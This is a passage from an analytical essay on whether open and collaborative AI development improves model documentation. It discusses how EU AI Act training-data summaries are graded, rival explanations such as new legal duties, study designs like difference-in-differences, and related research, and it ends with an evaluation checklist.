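Outside scoring varies in quality too. Blankvoort and colleagues assess each training-data summary with up to 242 checks, weighted by importance. One researcher scored each summary, then a second reviewed the scores with the first, and they recorded no disagreements. This catches slips, but it is a weaker test than having two people score independently, because someone who has seen an answer is more likely to accept it. They partly make up for this by publishing the scores for every check, so readers can challenge individual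 decisions.

Published scores can also vary by page or date. The lab's page on Apertus 1.5, the Swiss model, gave its summary little more than half marks. But in December 2026 the lab graded the same summary B+ and A+ on its main list, and on its scale 82.5 per cent earns a B+. The lab may have rescored the summary or corrected an error. If the grades on the main list are right, Apertus 1.5 did at least as well as SmolLM3, Hugging Face's model, and the low percentages should not count against it.

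Brundage and colleagues propose rules to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to a developer, developers could not choose an auditor for being lenient, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, an auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception. They do not think auditors can reach the top two levels yet. A university consortium that has released its weights, data and code would probably not need such an elaborate audit, because outsiders can already check much of its work.

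### Did openness cause the change?

Even if the new card really is better and independent scorers agree, openness is only one possible reason. The universities that agreed to share their work may already have taken documentation seriously, which would be a selection effect. Their earlier model cards would give some indication. If most of the eight had always written good cards, the programme may have brought together people who were already careful rather than improved how they worked.

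Selection can also arise from the training data. A developer that is confident of its right to use its data can describe it in full and release it more safely. Bria AI earned high grades for its summary of Bria 3.2, a model it described as trained only on licensed data. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that the EU form asks for relatively little detail about such data. Uncontroversial data could therefore lead to both openness and good documentation, without either causing the other.

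Money and staff time are a simpler explanation. To study the effects of model cards, a Hugging Face employee on Liang and colleagues' team wrote cards for 42 models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged nearly 600 words and took about 40 minutes each, or about 28 hours in total. A grant that paid for one week of writing could therefore greatly improve a programme's documentation, whether or not its models were open. But the employee was writing up facts that were already available, and new risk tests would take much longer. Staff time could also explain why larger teams on Hugging Face document risks more often.

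The high transparency scores of companies that sell mainly to businesses suggest that a developer's business model can have a similar effect. Universities have few such customers, but a funder could put the same pressure on them by making documentation a condition of its grant.

### New legal duties

The law is an especially hard rival explanation to rule out, because it changed just as several open programmes were starting. Besides the training-data summary, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the duties apply to models that reach the EU market from 2 August 2025, and the Act's introductory text extends the copyright duty to models trained outside the EU.

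Developers of open-source models must publish the summary too, but the Act exempts most of them from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. If a programme's account of its data improved after August 2025, the law may be the reason. Comparing the documents that open and closed developers give to other companies will make any benefit of openness look smaller than it is, because the law requires those documents from closed developers but not from most open ones.

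The summaries show how strong this effect can be. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found only five documents from any developer, and were unsure whether one of them was meant as a summary. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August 2026. The lab had found 39 summaries within days and 80 by December, including at least one from each of the six companies.

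Some of the increase reflects longer searching and new models, but the six companies are unlikely to have all published summaries in the same year without the law. They could publish these without releasing any weights. A closed developer that had joined an open programme in early 2026 could easily have credited the programme for a document that the law was about to require anyway.

The law has done more to make companies produce documents than to make those documents informative. In December, most of the large companies' summaries still earned only a D+ or C for usefulness. The law firm WilmerHale reports in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* that the Commission can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific advisers, but does not plan to audit the summaries' content. This may be one reason for the low grades.

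Outside Europe, California has its own law on training-data disclosure. In January 2026, the news site PYMNTS reported that the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic were broad descriptions that did not name specific datasets (*AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute*).

### Study designs that could separate the causes

Researchers can allow for changes that affect everyone by using a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the group that changed and a similar group that did not, before and after the change, and subtract one trend from the other:

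effect = (A after − A before) − (B after − B before)

Suppose that a developer opens its models and its documentation score rises from 40 to 60, while the average for similar developers that stayed closed rises from 42 to 54. The developer improved by 20 points and the others by 12, so openness might explain the remaining 8. This calculation assumes that the developer's score would have followed the same trend as the others' if it had stayed closed. Researchers can make this assumption more credible by showing that the scores moved together in earlier years.

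One advantage of studying the same developer before and after it opens its models is that its culture and customers probably stay much the same. But companies seldom change only one thing. IBM, Mistral and AI21 Labs, for example, also released new models when they switched between open and closed flagships.

Comparing open and closed models that one company offers at the same time avoids some of these problems, but can go wrong in other ways. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and closed Gemini 3 Pro have identical grades for their training-data summaries, but the AI Accountability Lab complained in August 2026 that Google used a single document to cover the Gemma and Gemini Pro families. If so, both grades are for the same document and aren't evidence that openness makes no difference. OpenAI has published summaries for several closed models, while the lab lists its open-weight gpt-oss models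 as missing one. This counts slightly against openness, but it is only one company.

A second approach is to pair each multi-party project with a single-organisation project of similar size, date, budget and openness, choosing the pairs before reading the documentation. Apertus and Olmo 3 would make a reasonable pair, since both are fully open and come from public or non-profit institutions. One pair is not enough to settle the question, and there may not yet be enough multi-party projects to form 20 or 30 pairs. Matching also cannot remove differences in the teams' values, though researchers could score each team's earlier model cards and take the scores into account.

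Researchers can also study documentation rules that reach different groups at different times, using the groups still waiting as the comparison. The AI Act is staggered to some extent, because developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. Until then, researchers could compare the documentation of older and newer models and see whether open and closed developers respond differently. The comparison would be imperfect because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways and companies decide when to release them.

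Random timing would solve that problem, because the more careful groups would not all start first. Hugging Face could require a completed risk section from a random half of its organisational accounts in one year and from the rest in the next. A large collaboration could have outsiders review a random half of its working groups from the start and the others six months later. Neither experiment would cost much money.

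### Does any such study exist?

No published study appears to use one of these designs to measure how openness or shared development affects model documentation or risk evaluation. A few use similar methods to measure something else.

The most relevant study is *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025), which examines PyTorch, a popular software toolkit for building AI models. PyTorch had been open source for years under Meta's control. In September 2022, Meta transferred it to a new foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anyone could use and change the code before and after the transfer, so it changed who was in charge but not how open the project was. Most evidence on AI models cannot separate the effects of control from those of openness.

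Yue and Nagle followed 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023, including 964 people at 72 major outside companies. After the transfer, participation by outside companies rose by about 25 per cent and stayed higher. Meta's participation rose at first and then dropped sharply, so the total number of contributors increased only a little. Yue and Nagle call the decrease in Meta's contributions small in the April 2025 draft of *Igniting Innovation* and significant in another version.

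The increase in outside contributions came from chip manufacturers. They need PyTorch to work well on their hardware, and may have hesitated to invest in it while Meta could later change the software to their disadvantage. App developers and cloud companies, which mostly use PyTorch as it is, did not increase their contributions. The difference between chipmakers and other companies remained when the researchers also compared PyTorch with TensorFlow, a rival toolkit that Google controls.

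These results only partly support the collaboration view. Sharing control brought in outsiders, but mainly those with a commercial reason to take part, and the original owner contributed less. It is not obvious who would have a similar reason to document a language model's biases. The transfer of control was also incomplete, because PyTorch (2022) announced that the project's maintainers would continue to make technical decisions. Yue and Nagle counted contributions to software, which don't measure the quality of its documentation. Nagle's laboratory also receives funding from the Linux Foundation.

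*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) uses the release of Meta's LLaMA model in a similar way. Language model researchers became considerably more active on GitHub after the release, compared with contributors to projects unrelated to AI. The comparison excluded Meta employees. The study's researchers caution that their data do not support strong causal claims. Greater activity also need not include any work on safety.

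Liang and colleagues added model cards to 42 models, compared those models' weekly downloads with those of 92 similar models for three weeks before and after, and found a moderate increase. The experiment tested whether documentation affects downloads, rather than what improves documentation, but it shows that researchers can run experiments on model cards quickly and cheaply.

Without a study of the right kind, the eight universities should claim only that their new card has two more useful sections than the old one and that the new model refused more requests on one test. They cannot yet attribute either difference to openness.

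### Why early results need care

Very few collaborative programmes exist to study. OpenUK, a British organisation that promotes open technology, found in its July 2026 report *AI Openness: 3 Years on From Llama 2* that companies build most of the leading open models, while individuals and communities build many of the tools around them. Only two multi-party projects have FMTI scores, and Hugging Face helped to run both.

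Most of these programmes are also young. The lab has graded summaries for only two generations of Apertus. The transparency grade fell from A for the first to B+ for the second, while the usefulness grade stayed at A+. The drop might be the start of a decline or just a difference between two documents, and it will take several more releases to tell.

People who run a programme are often the first to report on it, as with BigScience, BigCode and Project Tapestry. Even when their reports are candid, outsiders might have chosen different measures, and readers cannot know which results the organisers decided not to pursue.

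Documentation tends to get the most attention around a launch. Bria AI earned a B+ and an A+ for the summary of its FIBO model, but the lab that graded it could not find one for the next version, FIBO 1.5. Collaborations are especially prone to this problem because their funding and volunteers may disappear once the model is finished. BigScience wound down most of its organised work before it released BLOOM. If a programme scores well in its first month, the same people should score it again after a year or two.

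Studies also tend to look at projects that survived and did well. Toma and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular of 944,178 listed models. They then removed models with short cards or cards in other languages, adapted models and several other groups, which left 48. This was sensible for testing whether a tool could handle detailed documentation, but the results may not apply to the obscure models that need the tool most. Research on collaborations has the same weakness, because a project that collapses before release leaves no model card to score. Researchers could avoid this by listing projects when they are announced and following all of them, including those that fail.

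Finally, most studies assess only the documentation, not its effects. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, reviewed for the non-profit Partnership on AI what developers publish about the effects of their models after release. They found little evidence that developers of open models track how people use them, partly because the models run on many different people's computers. Developers of closed models often monitor for misuse but seldom share what they find. A programme could therefore have an excellent risk section without anyone knowing whether it prevented any harm. The universities could start by recording which faults outsiders reported, how many the programme fixed, and whether any user decided against an unsuitable use after reading the card.

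### A short checklist

1. Can you find the document from the model's main page?
2. Does each section contain facts specific to this model, and did a person write or check them?
3. Has anyone outside the programme reproduced the main results, and did they have the access they needed?
4. Did the programme choose its measures in advance and compare itself with similar projects on the same questions?
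5. Did independent people do the scoring, and how often did they agree?
6. Could selection, money, staff time, customers or a new law explain the improvement?
7. Is there a comparison group that did not become more open or share its work?
8. Does the improvement still hold a year later, and has anyone acted on what the documents contain?
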